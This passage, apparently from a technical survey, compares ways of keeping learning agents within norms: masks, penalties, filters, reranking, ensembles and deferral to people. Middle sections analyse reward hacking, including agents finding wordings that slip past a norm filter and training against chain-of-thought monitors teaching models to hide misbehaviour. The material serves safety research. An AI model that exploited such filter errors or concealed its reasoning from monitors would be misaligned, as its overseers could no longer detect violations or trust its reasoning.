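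With a penalty of 6 for each flagged action, the route is still worth taking, but the agent may never learn this. On its first visit, it doesn't yet know that a delivery follows, so it records −6 for letting itself in. On the next visit, it compares −6 with 0 for giving up. Going in once more would raise the estimate to 3, but an agent that always takes the highest estimate never does, and one that samples from a softmax does so about once in 400 visits.

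An agent that stores its past steps and learns from them repeatedly, as CALM does, can make this correction without a second visit, but only if the first visit ended with a reward. If the medicine were in one of several rooms, the agent would probably leave without it the first time, and it would then avoid the clinic.

A deduction of 10 works more like the mask. At first, the agent enters on about one in 22,000 visits. If the deduction affects only the choice of action, a successful visit can raise the stored value to 9, and the agent then enters 27% of the time. But such a visit is unlikely. In Jiminy Cricket, agents trained for at most 15,000 steps in eight parallel copies of a game, and few of those steps would be at any one door.

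### When a penalty spreads to other places

Neural networks add another problem, because what an agent learns in one state also changes its behaviour in similar states. Zabounidis and colleagues studied this in Craftax, where "descend" works only on a staircase. Everywhere else, the agent learns that the action is useless. The same network parameters produce the probabilities in every state, so "descend" also becomes less likely on staircases that the agent hasn't reached yet. For a simplified network, they prove that its probability there is at most

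e^(−K) / n

where n is the number of actions and K is the sum of all the downward pushes so far. In the experiment, the probability of descending on a staircase started at 1 in 43 and fell below 1 in 10,000 within 50 million frames. It stayed below 1% for more than 100 million. With a mask, it remained high, because a masked action gets no gradient. The unmasked agent eventually recovered and reached a return of 43.9, compared with 45.6 with the mask, so the main cost was time.

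Norm penalties could have the same effect. An agent penalized for taking things in shops may also stop taking its own things. The proof requires the unwanted action to be worse than the best alternative in every state visited so far, and a large enough penalty would ensure this. A mask that blocks "take" only in shops would avoid the problem.

### Masks and penalties as the maps grow

Huang and Ontañón compared masks and penalties in their strategy game. The agent earns 1 point for harvesting a resource and 1 for bringing it back to base, up to about 40 points in an episode of 200 steps. At each step it selects a unit by its position on the map, and usually only two positions are valid. A random choice is therefore valid 12.5% of the time on a 4 × 4 map, but only about 0.35% of the time on a 24 × 24 map.

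Each agent trained for 500,000 steps, with penalties of 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for an invalid action, and the results are averaged over four runs. The last two columns give the share of training that passed before the first reward.

| Map | Return with mask | Best return with a penalty | First reward with mask | First reward with a penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 40 | 0.07% | 0.51–0.53% |
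| 10 × 10 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.05% | 1.57–3.43% |
| 16 × 16 | 40 | 1.00 | 0.08% | 0.44% |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.07% | 1.40–1.92% |

On the 10 × 10 map, the agent with the mask found its first reward after about 250 steps, and the slowest agent with a penalty took about 17,000. (The paper's text links that slowest time to the penalty of 0.01, but its table gives it for the penalty of 1.)

On larger maps, an agent with no penalty did just as badly as the penalized agents and spent almost all its actions on invalid selections, so the penalties weren't the main reason for the failures there. The penalties mostly stopped the invalid selections, but the agents still didn't learn to harvest. The largest penalty, 1, did cause harm on the smallest map, where other agents succeeded. The agent trained with it found a reward early in training but learned little except how to avoid penalties, and it ended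 with a return of 0 and no invalid selections.

Two of these findings should also apply to norms: a mask prevents unwanted actions from the first step, and a large penalty can produce an agent that achieves nothing. The gain in learning speed probably won't apply. On the largest map, the mask for invalid actions removes about 574 of 576 positions, while a norm model usually flags a minority of the options, so the agent still has to search through most of them. A norm mask also removes actions that are possible and sometimes useful, whereas an agent loses nothing by never trying an invalid action. With a norm mask, the agent can't discover cases like those Li and colleagues describe, where a minor wrong avoids worse ones later.

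*Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* tested masks on possible actions. In one task, the agent restocks a warehouse, and two masks limit its orders using a standard rule of thumb. With unpredictable delivery times, the average costs were:

| Cost of a lost sale, compared with storing an item | No mask | Orders close to the rule | Orders at least as large as the rule |
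| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 3.27 | 3.56 | 3.79 |
| Four times as high | 8.31 | 7.93 | 8.11 |

The rule works better when lost sales are expensive, and the masks helped in that case. When the costs were equal, the masks kept the agent from finding cheaper orders, even after a million training steps. A norm model that is right about theft but wrong about door codes could likewise help in one part of a task and harm another.

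In another task, the agent may switch off an electrical load only a limited number of times a day, and it finds out at the end of the day whether it kept the peak low enough. It never learned to solve the task without a mask, but with one that allowed switching off only when forecast demand was high, it solved every test case as long as the forecasts were perfect. The mask kept it from using up its few chances early in the day. A norm mask could help in the same way if a violation ends the run, for example because a guard throws the agent out of the building.

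### The Jiminy Cricket training curves

Hendrycks and colleagues plotted Immorality against training steps and found that the agent with policy shaping took immoral actions at a lower rate than plain CALM at every step of training. They consider this a promising approach to safe exploration, because an agent shouldn't have to learn by trial and error that murder is bad. The paper's final scores average only the last 50 episodes, which excludes the violations an agent commits while learning. Hendrycks and colleagues don't discuss how quickly the agents with a reward penalty improved.

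Another of their results helps explain the curve. An agent that chose among CALM's proposed commands using random action values had an average Immorality of 2.75, compared with 3.13 for the trained CALM agent. The difference comes from *Starcross* and *Moonmist*. In the other 23 games, the trained agent averaged 2.53 and the random one 2.60. Most of CALM's violations therefore don't seem to result from learning that immoral actions earn reward. Policy shaping can remove these violations from the start with little loss of reward.

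A more competent agent would lose more from masking. In the expert walkthroughs, 17.2% of rewarded actions are immoral, and even a perfect mask would forbid these, along with anything the player can reach only through them.

The experts' average Immorality for finishing the games is 14.12, but this covers five starting points, four of them partway through a game. From the beginning, the average is 22.76. Each fifth of the walkthrough adds between 3.5 and 5.5, so immoral actions occur throughout the games. The expert's Immorality also varies widely by game. It is 0 in *Deadline* and 37.6 in *Zork II*, so a perfect mask would leave the *Deadline* walkthrough intact and probably block the one for *Zork II*.

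Policy shaping barely slowed CALM, but CALM completes less than 4% of a game, so it rarely reaches a point where an immoral action is the only way forward. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much shaping would hinder an agent that could finish the games.

### Learning costs while exploring

Agents with a budget have to learn how much cost each action incurs, and they keep acting while their estimates are still poor. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for constrained learning, measures how far an agent exceeds its budget on average throughout training. In a task with a simulated humanoid robot, every method met the budget at the end of training, but all except one had exceeded it earlier.

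Gao, Ding and colleagues trace many such violations to cost estimates that are too low (*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, 2025). They explain that the estimates contain random errors and that an agent trying to reduce its cost favours the action with the lowest estimate. Suppose two actions each have a true cost of 0.40, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 0.10 too high or too low. The lower estimate is 0.30 in three cases out of four and 0.50 otherwise, so it averages only 0.35.

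CPO and the PID Lagrangian method both consistently underestimated cost during training, compared with true costs averaged over 1,000 episodes. This made dangerous areas look safe enough to explore. One remedy stores recent unsafe states and adds a cost to states that resemble them, with a correction to stop the estimates from rising too far. It reduced violations significantly at a similar level of reward. With a norm model, however, false alarms would also be stored. A single false alarm at the clinic door could make the agent avoid similar doors elsewhere.

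Underestimating costs may matter more when violations are rare. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) tested agents that favour actions whose rewards are uncertain but could be high. In a speed-control task, this exploration raised costs during training, while a version that takes cost into account kept them within the limit. In a navigation task with few obstacles, the exploration method made little difference. The agents in that task underestimated the cost early on and exceeded the limit in both training and testing. Serious norm violations are often rare too, so better exploration alone might not prevent them.

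*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) limits the cost of each step rather than the total cost. It counts only the excess over each limit, so staying under the limit elsewhere can't make up for a violation. The agent may still exceed the limits while it explores, but the aim is for the average excess per episode to shrink towards zero as episodes accumulate.

### Exploring with less harm

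One option is to start with a high threshold and lower it during training. At τ = 0.7, the clinic agent can let itself in with the door code and learns that calling the owner is worth 7.29. If the engineer then lowers τ to 0.5, the mask blocks that route, and the value of the call falls back to 0 as the agent keeps learning. The schedule doesn't correct the false alarm, but the engineer can check which blocked steps reduce reward the most and have a person review them. The agent commits more violations while the threshold is high, so this approach suits games and simulators best. The operations research study calls for masks that adapt as the agent learns but didn't test any.

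SOOPER, the method in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), starts with a conservative policy trained on logged data or in a simulator. Before each real action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the agent takes the action and then follows the conservative policy. If the total is below the budget β, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the conservative policy takes over. The estimate is higher where the agent's world model is uncertain, so the agent can try a wider range of actions as the model improves.

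The agent practises inside the world model. A simulated run ends wherever the conservative policy would have taken over in reality, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward that policy would have earned. This encourages it to find better routes that stay within the budget. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every real episode. The proof assumes, among other things, that the conservative policy is safe and that the environment responds smoothly to small changes.

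The proof covers uncertainty about the environment but not errors in the costs. With a budget of 0.2, the false alarm at the clinic door would end every simulated run there, just as it stops the agent in reality. An engineer could let simulated runs continue past flagged actions without harming anyone. But the world model can't predict what is behind the door if its training data contains no examples of anyone going in.

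Logged data can supply those examples. Q-learning can use steps that someone else took, so a record of an employee using the code and collecting the medicine would be enough to give the route a value. But careful employees rarely break windows, so such records have gaps, and an agent may greatly overestimate the value of an action that the data doesn't cover. A common precaution is to penalize the agent for going beyond the data. This does no harm in the case of a break-in, because the agent doesn't need to know what reward a break-in would bring.

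## How each method rewards exploiting the norm model's errors

The more widely an agent explores, the more of the norm model's mistakes it encounters, and some of those mistakes raise its score. Reward hacking occurs when an agent raises its measured score in a way that fails to serve the goal behind the score, or even harms it. The agent doesn't need to intend to cheat, because a method that searches for the highest score will choose a wrongly scored action if that action scores highest.

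In the clinic, a kinder phrasing such as "I borrow the spare key from next door" might lower the norm score for taking the key from 0.40 to 0.04. With a reward penalty weight of λ = 6, this raises the value of taking the key from 6.60 to 8.76. Calling the owner is worth 6.99, so the agent now takes the key.

False alarms don't offset missed violations. When the norm model wrongly flags a permitted action, the action's value falls and the agent takes it less often, but the agent keeps taking forbidden actions that earn reward and go unflagged. A norm model that errs equally in both directions on a test set may therefore err mostly in the agent's favour on the actions the trained agent takes.

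Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out a simple case in which the measured score is the true quality X plus an independent random error Z. If both are normally distributed around zero, a candidate with measured score x has an expected true quality of

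x × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the error varies as much as the quality does, only half of any apparent advantage is real, but choosing a higher-scoring candidate still helps a little. True quality can fall only if the errors follow a different pattern, such as clustering among the highest scores. Missed norm violations can cluster there because a violation is often the fastest way to the reward.

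### How hard each method searches

Suppose the agent can word the break-in at the clinic in 100 ways, and the norm model catches 99 of them. Each break-in is worth 10, calling the owner is worth 7.29, and the agent samples from a softmax. If the agent learned from the task reward alone, it proposes a break-in more than 99.9% of the time and is equally likely to use any of the wordings. If no proposal passes the filter, the system calls the owner. The table shows how often a decision ends in a break-in.

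| Use of the norm model | Missed break-ins | Flagged break-ins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filter after training, one try | 1% | 0% |
| Filter after training, up to three tries | 3% | 0% |
| Filter after training, best of 8 candidates | 8% | 0% |
| Filter after training, best of 64 candidates | 47% | 0% |
| Filter after training, unlimited tries | 94% | 0% |
| Shield in training, blocked action credited with the call's reward | 13% | 0% |
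| Penalty of 6 in training for flagged wordings | 76% | 19% |
| Penalty of 10 in training for flagged wordings | 93% | 0.4% |
| Mask in training | 94% | 0% |

With a single try, an agent behind a filter produces the missed wording only by chance. An agent that trains with the norm model gets the full 10 only for that wording, so repeated updates make it more likely. A mask has this effect as much as a penalty does, even though it prevents the agent from carrying out flagged actions. A learned cost with a budget also has this effect, and a rising λ widens the gap between the wordings the norm model catches and the one it misses.

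The agent breaks in 95% of the time with a penalty of 6 and 94% of the time with a penalty of 10, but the violation rate according to the norm model drops from 19% to 0.4%. An engineer who looked only at the norm scores would conclude that the larger penalty had worked.

If the filter allows only a few tries, the table supports the natural ranking, with training methods first, reranking second and a filter added afterwards last. Sampling until a proposal passes gives the same result as a mask, although here it would take about 94 proposals on average.

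An agent that can observe the filter may need far fewer attempts to get past it. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), language models can adapt to a reward signal while in use, by learning from the conversation or reflecting on their own output. Naming the broken rule helped the agents in *LEANGUARD* stop repeating blocked calls, but it could also help an agent find a wording that passes the guard.

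### How far the best of n can move an agent

Best-of-n sampling is reranking that always selects the highest-scoring of n candidates. The usual measure of how far this moves the agent's behaviour is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the selected candidates. It is zero if selection leaves the probabilities unchanged.

To calculate it, replace each candidate's score by its rank u among everything the agent might produce, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A random candidate's rank is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range. The highest of n ranks has the density nuⁿ⁻¹, so the divergence is the average of log n + (n − 1) log u. Under this density, log u averages −1/n, which gives

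KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The result is 1.2 for 8 candidates, 3.2 for 64 and 5.9 for 1,000. The derivation assumes that candidates never tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the formula is in general an upper bound. For example, an agent with only two equally likely outputs can't move further than log 2, about 0.7, however many candidates it draws.

The formula gives the distance but not the direction, so an engineer can't use it to tell whether selection favours violations. If 1% of candidates are violations that the norm model misses, the probability that at least one appears among 64 independent samples is 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or about 0.47. Whether the system selects one depends on how it combines the scores.

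Suppose the missed violation has a task score of 10 and a norm score of 0.30, and the pool also contains the call to the owner, with a task score of 7.29 and a norm score of 0.05. Filtering at τ = 0.5 and then choosing the highest task score picks the violation every time it appears. A weighted sum picks it only if λ is below 10.8, and a rule that puts the norm score first never picks it. If the violation's norm score were 0.02, it would win under all three rules. Choosing at random among the approved candidates would keep the violation rate near 1%.

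### Measurements of overoptimization

Gao and colleagues measured the effect with language models. Because human labels are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers and called its output the gold score. They then trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels and optimized a language model against these proxies with either reinforcement learning or best-of-n. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

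If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores followed these curves, with constants a and b that differ between the methods:

best-of-n: d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b. It was fitted to data with up to 1,000 candidates and also predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues' comparison of reinforcement learning and best-of-n partly tests the ranking. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further in KL divergence before its gold score peaked, but they warn against using KL to compare different methods, because some changes to a model increase KL without affecting the proxy or gold score. When measured by proxy score instead, the two methods looked similar. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores at first, but later reached a higher gold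 score than best-of-n.

Training on a flawed score is therefore not always worse than reranking at the same level of optimization. The reason to rank it first is that it can optimize further. Best-of-n needs exponentially more candidates to go further, whereas each training update starts from the policy that the last one produced. The experiment compared only these two methods and used models of general preferences, so the ranking of masks and shields is based on reasoning like that in the table.

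Later work asked when reranking starts to do harm. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound how far best-of-n falls short of a good comparison policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall is at most

C/N + ε√N

where N is the number of candidates, C measures how rarely the model produces good responses, and ε is the typical (root mean square) error of the reward model. More candidates shrink the first term because a good response is more likely to be among them. But they increase the second, because the pool also contains more responses that the reward model overrates. The researchers prove that in some cases the shortfall really does grow with N in this way, so a small average error doesn't by itself guarantee that a large N is safe.

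They also tested how much this matters. The table shows the change in accuracy on elementary school maths problems when a small model, Phi-3-Mini, generated 8,192 answers and a reward model guided the choice among them. The last column uses a more cautious selection rule, explained below, whose strength was tuned for each case.

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-n | Cautious selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
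| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| GEMMA-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| LLAMA-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ARMO-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

With the weakest reward model, picking the best of 8,192 answers was worse than not picking. The selection rule made almost no difference with the two strongest models. Many of the differences across the paper's tasks are not statistically significant.

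Khalaf and colleagues call the point after which true quality falls the hacking threshold. With best-of-n, the curve has at most one turning point if true quality has a single peak as the proxy score increases, which would make the threshold easy to find. Their theorem, which covers best-of-n, states the same result for any bounded measure of true quality, but this is too broad. If true quality rises and falls repeatedly as the proxy score increases, the curve can too. For example, if true quality is 1 + sin(log(−log u)), where u is the rank defined above, best-of-n does worst at about 4 candidates, best at about 82 and worst again at about 1,900. A norm model with several separate blind spots may not satisfy the single-peak condition.

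### A safety filter followed by a ranking

The closest test of a norm filter comes from Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*. Their system draws N responses, removes those that a learned safety model rejects and returns the remaining response with the highest reward score. They call it safety hacking when the selected response is unsafe despite passing the filter.

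In a simulated example, 39% of candidates are safe and approved, 1% are unsafe and approved, and the filter correctly rejects the rest. The unsafe candidates are actually worse, but their reward scores contain five times as much random error, so a few score very highly. With 64 candidates, the pool contains an unsafe candidate that the filter approved 47% of the time, and one is selected about 10% of the time, as calculated from these settings. With 8,192 candidates, an unsafe one was selected 99.96% of the time. The share of unsafe candidates was the same in both cases, so this result couldn't be predicted from the filter's accuracy alone.

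Wachi and colleagues then used the language model Qwen2.5-7B to generate 256 responses to each of 714 test prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. They filtered the responses with Llama Guard and used a second classifier, from the HarmBench benchmark, as the standard for what was unsafe.

| Reward model used for ranking | Unsafe with 1 candidate | Unsafe with 256 | Only unsafe responses passed | An unsafe response outscored a safe one |
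| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |

The last two columns break down the result for 256 candidates. Both rows used the same filter and candidates, so only the ranking explains the difference. Beaver tended to give high scores to the responses the filter missed, and Skywork did so less. In an agent, the task score does the ranking instead of these reward models. The rise with Beaver is therefore the more relevant warning for a task like the clinic, where the violation has the highest task value.

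These were single responses drawn independently. Wachi and colleagues suggest that using earlier scores to steer later candidates may amplify a filter's errors more, but they didn't test this.

### Training against a monitor

Some norm models can read the agent's chain of thought as well as its actions. Many language-model agents write out this step-by-step reasoning before they act. In the plan with the borrowed key, the agent might write that the plants are only a pretext, which no single action reveals. If an engineer penalizes that sentence during training, the agent can avoid the penalty by dropping the plan, but it keeps the reward if it drops only the sentence. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that training against a monitor can teach a model to conceal its misbehaviour.

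OpenAI accidentally took this risk in some of its training by showing the chain of thought to graders that affected the reward. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* warns that such grading may teach models to produce misleading reasoning. Redwood Research's outside assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

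OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, sets out initial guidelines for training the company's most capable models. As The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports, the guidelines call for hiding the chain of thought from automated graders so that models don't learn to evade monitors that read it. They also advise developers not to reinforce reward hacks and to tune graders to penalize attempts to exploit the test environment.

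For norms, this would mean using one model to score actions and results for the reward, and another to read the reasoning without influencing training. The first model will miss some pretexts. A filter that reads the reasoning at decision time could catch them without teaching the agent to hide them, as long as the agent doesn't learn from the filter's decisions. An agent that later imitates its own approved runs, as MorAL does, would be training against the filter.

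### Held-out models, retraining and limits on optimization

An engineer can keep a second norm model out of both training and selection and use it only to check the results. In the experiment with Llama Guard, that model classified every selected response as safe, whether the system drew 1 candidate or 256. By the HarmBench classifier's labels, which Wachi and colleagues don't treat as the truth, the unsafe share grew from 9.1% to 13.4% with Beaver. But a second norm model can't detect an error that it shares with the first, and it stops being independent as soon as an engineer uses its scores to choose between versions of the agent.

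Retraining addresses the errors directly, because people label the actions that the agent now favours and the norm model learns from these labels. Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization. Four times as much data improved the gold score substantially, but going through the same data four times instead of once made no difference. This supports collecting new labels, although the study didn't test labels for the actions of an agent that was already exploiting the proxy.

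Dai and colleagues came closer to that in *Safe RLHF* by collecting new human judgements between rounds, but their results don't show how much of the improvement came from the new labels. Each retrained norm model also has its own errors, so one round is unlikely to be enough for an agent that keeps learning.

The remaining option is to optimize less. In reinforcement learning, engineers often subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the original model. Gao and colleagues found that this had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early and didn't raise the score attainable at a given distance, though they caution that the result may depend on their settings. For reranking, Khalaf and colleagues developed HedgeTune, which estimates the best number of candidates from a sample of true scores. They tested a tuned version that sampled among candidates instead of always taking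 the top one, using a proxy that was wrong only about the top 5% of responses. From around 50 candidates upwards, it achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n. True scores are hard to obtain for norms because someone has to judge the sampled cases correctly.

The cautious rule from Huang and colleagues gives each candidate with score r the weight

max(0, (r − c) / h)

and samples in proportion to the weights. The engineer chooses h, and the program sets c so that the weights average 1. For four candidates with scores of 9, 7, 7 and 5, h = 1 gives the top candidate a probability of 67%. With h = 4 it gets 37.5%, and even the lowest gets 12.5%. The top score still has an advantage, but a larger h leaves more of the probability to the other candidates. A candidate that the reward model overrates by enough can still take all of it, as the top one would here with a score of 12 and h =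 1.

Wachi and colleagues apply this rule to candidates that have passed a filter, and they cap very high scores first to limit such concentration. They prove that if a fraction q of the approved candidates is unsafe, the chance of selecting an unsafe one is at most

q + √((D − 1) q(1 − q))

where D is the average squared weight. In the example, D is 2 for h = 1 and 1.125 for h = 4. If 1% of a larger approved pool were unsafe, the same values of D would limit the chance to about 11% and 4.5%, however many candidates the agent drew.

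The limit can't remove violations that the filter has let through. It can also weaken a ranking that happens to favour safe responses. With Skywork and 256 candidates, the cautious rule selected an unsafe response 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for taking the highest score.

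## Carrying the norm model's uncertainty into the choice: thresholds, ensembles and deferral

Cautious sampling limits how much an agent can gain from a wrong norm score. An engineer can also try to identify doubtful scores and have the agent act differently on them. A score near 0.5 is an ambiguous sign of doubt because it can mean three different things.

A score of 0.5 from the norm model may be noise. If the engineer retrained the model with a different random seed, the score might come out at 0.3 or 0.7, and averaging several such scores would remove much of the error. The score may instead reflect an unfamiliar situation, such as a robot letting itself in with a door code. Averaging does little then, because every version of the model lacks relevant examples. Finally, the score may be accurate because people disagree, as the crowdworkers who judged the Jiminy Cricket transcripts often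 did, so more data would only make the estimate of 0.5 more precise.

ETHICS excludes contested scenarios, so a 0.5 from the RoBERTa classifier trained on it probably reflects noise or unfamiliar text.

### Deriving the threshold from the costs

A norm model is calibrated if its scores match actual frequencies, so that about 40% of the actions it scores at 0.40 are violations. With calibrated scores, an engineer can calculate the threshold. Let M be the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. If an action is a violation with probability p, allowing it has an expected cost of pM and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. The two are equal at

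τ = F / (F + M)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold τ is 0.5. If a miss is four times as bad, τ is 0.2, and the clinic agent may no longer take the key. The threshold of 0.39 in Jiminy Cricket would be right if a miss were about 1.6 times as bad as a false alarm, but Hendrycks and colleagues chose it to produce a certain false-alarm rate.

Scores are often poorly calibrated. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual training method for reward models gives a preference held with 51% confidence the same label as one held with 99%. It suggests keeping the annotators' confidence and training with the Brier score, the squared difference between the model's probability and the label. If three people in five call an action wrong, the label is then 0.6 instead of 1, and a norm model learns to output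 0.6.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 5% of an agent's proposed actions are violations, and the norm model catches 90% of them with a false-alarm rate of 11%. Out of 1,000 actions, 50 are violations, and the model flags 45 of these. It also flags about 105 of the 950 permitted actions, so only 30% of its alarms are correct. The same model does much better or worse at other base rates:

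| Share of actions that are violations | Share of alarms that are correct |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 89% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 5% | 30% |
| 1% | 8% |

The base rate also affects calibration. Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated on a dataset where half the examples are violations, like the paired scenarios in ETHICS. If only 5% of the agent's actions are violations, and the actions otherwise resemble the dataset, the odds of a violation are 19 times lower at every score. A score of 0.95 then means a 50% chance of a violation, and a score of 0.50 means 5%. To block actions with a true violation probability above 20%, the engineer must set the threshold on the raw score at 0.83.

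An agent can change the base rate of violations by learning. If it stops proposing most of the violations that the norm model catches, false alarms make up a larger share of the remaining flags.

### Ensembles

One way to detect noise is to train several norm models and compare their scores. Suppose five models score taking the neighbour's key at 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7. Their mean is 0.40 and their standard deviation is 0.23. An engineer can combine them in several ways:

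| Rule | Score for the key | Score if all five models gave 0.40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Mean plus one standard deviation | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Highest score | 0.70 | 0.40 |

At τ = 0.5, the mean allows the key and the other two rules block it. These more cautious rules distinguish a mean score of 0.40 on which the models disagree from one on which they agree. They also raise the score of any permitted action that the models disagree about, so they cause more false alarms.

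#### Two studies from 2023

Researchers first tested such rules on reward models for language models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used Gao and colleagues' set-up with a large "gold" reward model. They trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds. In some tests they flipped 25% of the labels, because human annotators typically agree only 60% to 75% of the time.

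The experiments compared three ways of combining the rewards from an ensemble: taking the mean, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. The last two are more cautious, and neither led to overoptimization in best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 candidates. The mean did when the labels were noisy. Ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original model to prevent overoptimization. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

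Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data. They trained five language models from scratch, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But on two of the tasks, two reward models built from different language models disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

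This variety was useful. On a summarization task, an ensemble built from different original models achieved a win rate of 90% over the starting model. An ensemble whose members shared an original model achieved 87.3%, and single reward models averaged 85.3%. (A larger reward model acted as the judge.)

However, the ensembles didn't prevent errors that all their members shared. About 8% of the answers in one set of preference data were lists, but after reinforcement learning against the ensemble, the share rose to roughly 50%. Summaries doubled in length on one task, and on another they became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. An ensemble of norm models would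 therefore detect noise better than unfamiliarity. If no training example involved a door code, for instance, all five models might mistake using one for burglary.

#### How many models an ensemble is worth

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, describe this limit mathematically. Suppose J models have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ. Averaging them reduces the variance of the error as much as averaging

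J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent models would. At ρ = 0.5, five models are worth 1.7 independent ones, and 100 models are worth just under 2.

The correlation also matters when an agent picks the best-scoring of N candidates. If large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution and the mean score has no constant bias, then on average the winner's score is too favourable by at most √(2v log N), where v is the variance of the ensemble's error. With eight candidates and a standard error of 0.2 per model, this limit is 0.41 for one model, 0.32 for five models at ρ = 0.5, and 0.18 for five independent models.

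Afrin and Shihab also prove that nobody can detect shared errors from the models' scores alone. If all five norm scores are 0.3 too low, they look identical to correct scores for a milder action. An engineer needs outside evidence, such as human labels. Using a single stronger model as the standard is risky because its random errors look like an error shared by the whole ensemble. Two standards with independent errors can correct for this.

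#### How cautious to be

Hahami and colleagues show that the common ways of combining scores belong to one formula. Rewritten for norm scores n₁ … n_J, it is

k log[(exp(n₁/k) + … + exp(n_J/k)) / J]

A very large k gives the mean, and a k close to zero gives the highest score. For the key, k = 0.2 gives 0.51. A common shortcut, which adds the variance divided by 2k to the mean, gives a similar 0.53. But at k = 0.05 the shortcut gives 0.92, higher than any of the five models' scores, while the full formula gives 0.63.

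Small ensembles also give unreliable estimates of the disagreement between models. With five members and normally distributed scores, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71% of the true value. Whether the key passes could therefore depend on which five models the engineer happened to train.

According to *UMM-RM* (2025), giving a single network several output layers takes less computation than running several models. The members of such an ensemble share most of their parameters, so they probably share many errors too. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) instead penalizes outputs whose internal features lie far from those of the starting model's outputs. Norm models could use a similar distance measure to detect unfamiliar situations even when all the scores agree.

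*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) combines disagreement between models with disagreement between annotators and reduces the reward when either is high. Singha reports 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking in the best case. For norms, a single discount would treat a contested moral question the same as a badly trained model.

Caution during training can also lead to more exploitation of a reward model later. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports this effect in language models that were trained more conservatively on fixed data and then continued learning from new experience.

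### When to hand over the decision

If a score remains doubtful, the agent can defer the decision to a person. Chow worked out the best rule for this in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) describes a two-class version in which any mistake has a loss of 1 and deferral has a loss of c. The agent should defer when the probability p of either class lies between c and 1 − c. At c = 0.2, it decides by itself only when p is below 0.2 or above 0.8. The decision changes only when p crosses one of these limits, so the scores need to be accurate mainly near them. If c is above 0.5, deferral is never worthwhile, because guessing at random has an expected loss of 0.5.

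The same reasoning works for unequal costs. Suppose a miss costs 4, a false alarm 1 and a question 0.4:

| First step | Probability of a violation | Expected cost of allowing | Expected cost of blocking | Cost of asking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Break the window | 0.95 | 3.80 | **0.05** | 0.40 |
| Take a neighbour's key without asking | 0.40 | 1.60 | 0.60 | **0.40** |
| Call the owner | 0.05 | **0.20** | 0.95 | 0.40 |

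The agent should ask about the key and decide the other two by itself.

The rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exact, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. If the norm model wrongly scored an unfamiliar theft at 0.02, the agent would not ask about it. An engineer could reduce this risk by making the agent also defer when the ensemble disagrees or the text is unlike the training data.

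#### Learning when a person would do better

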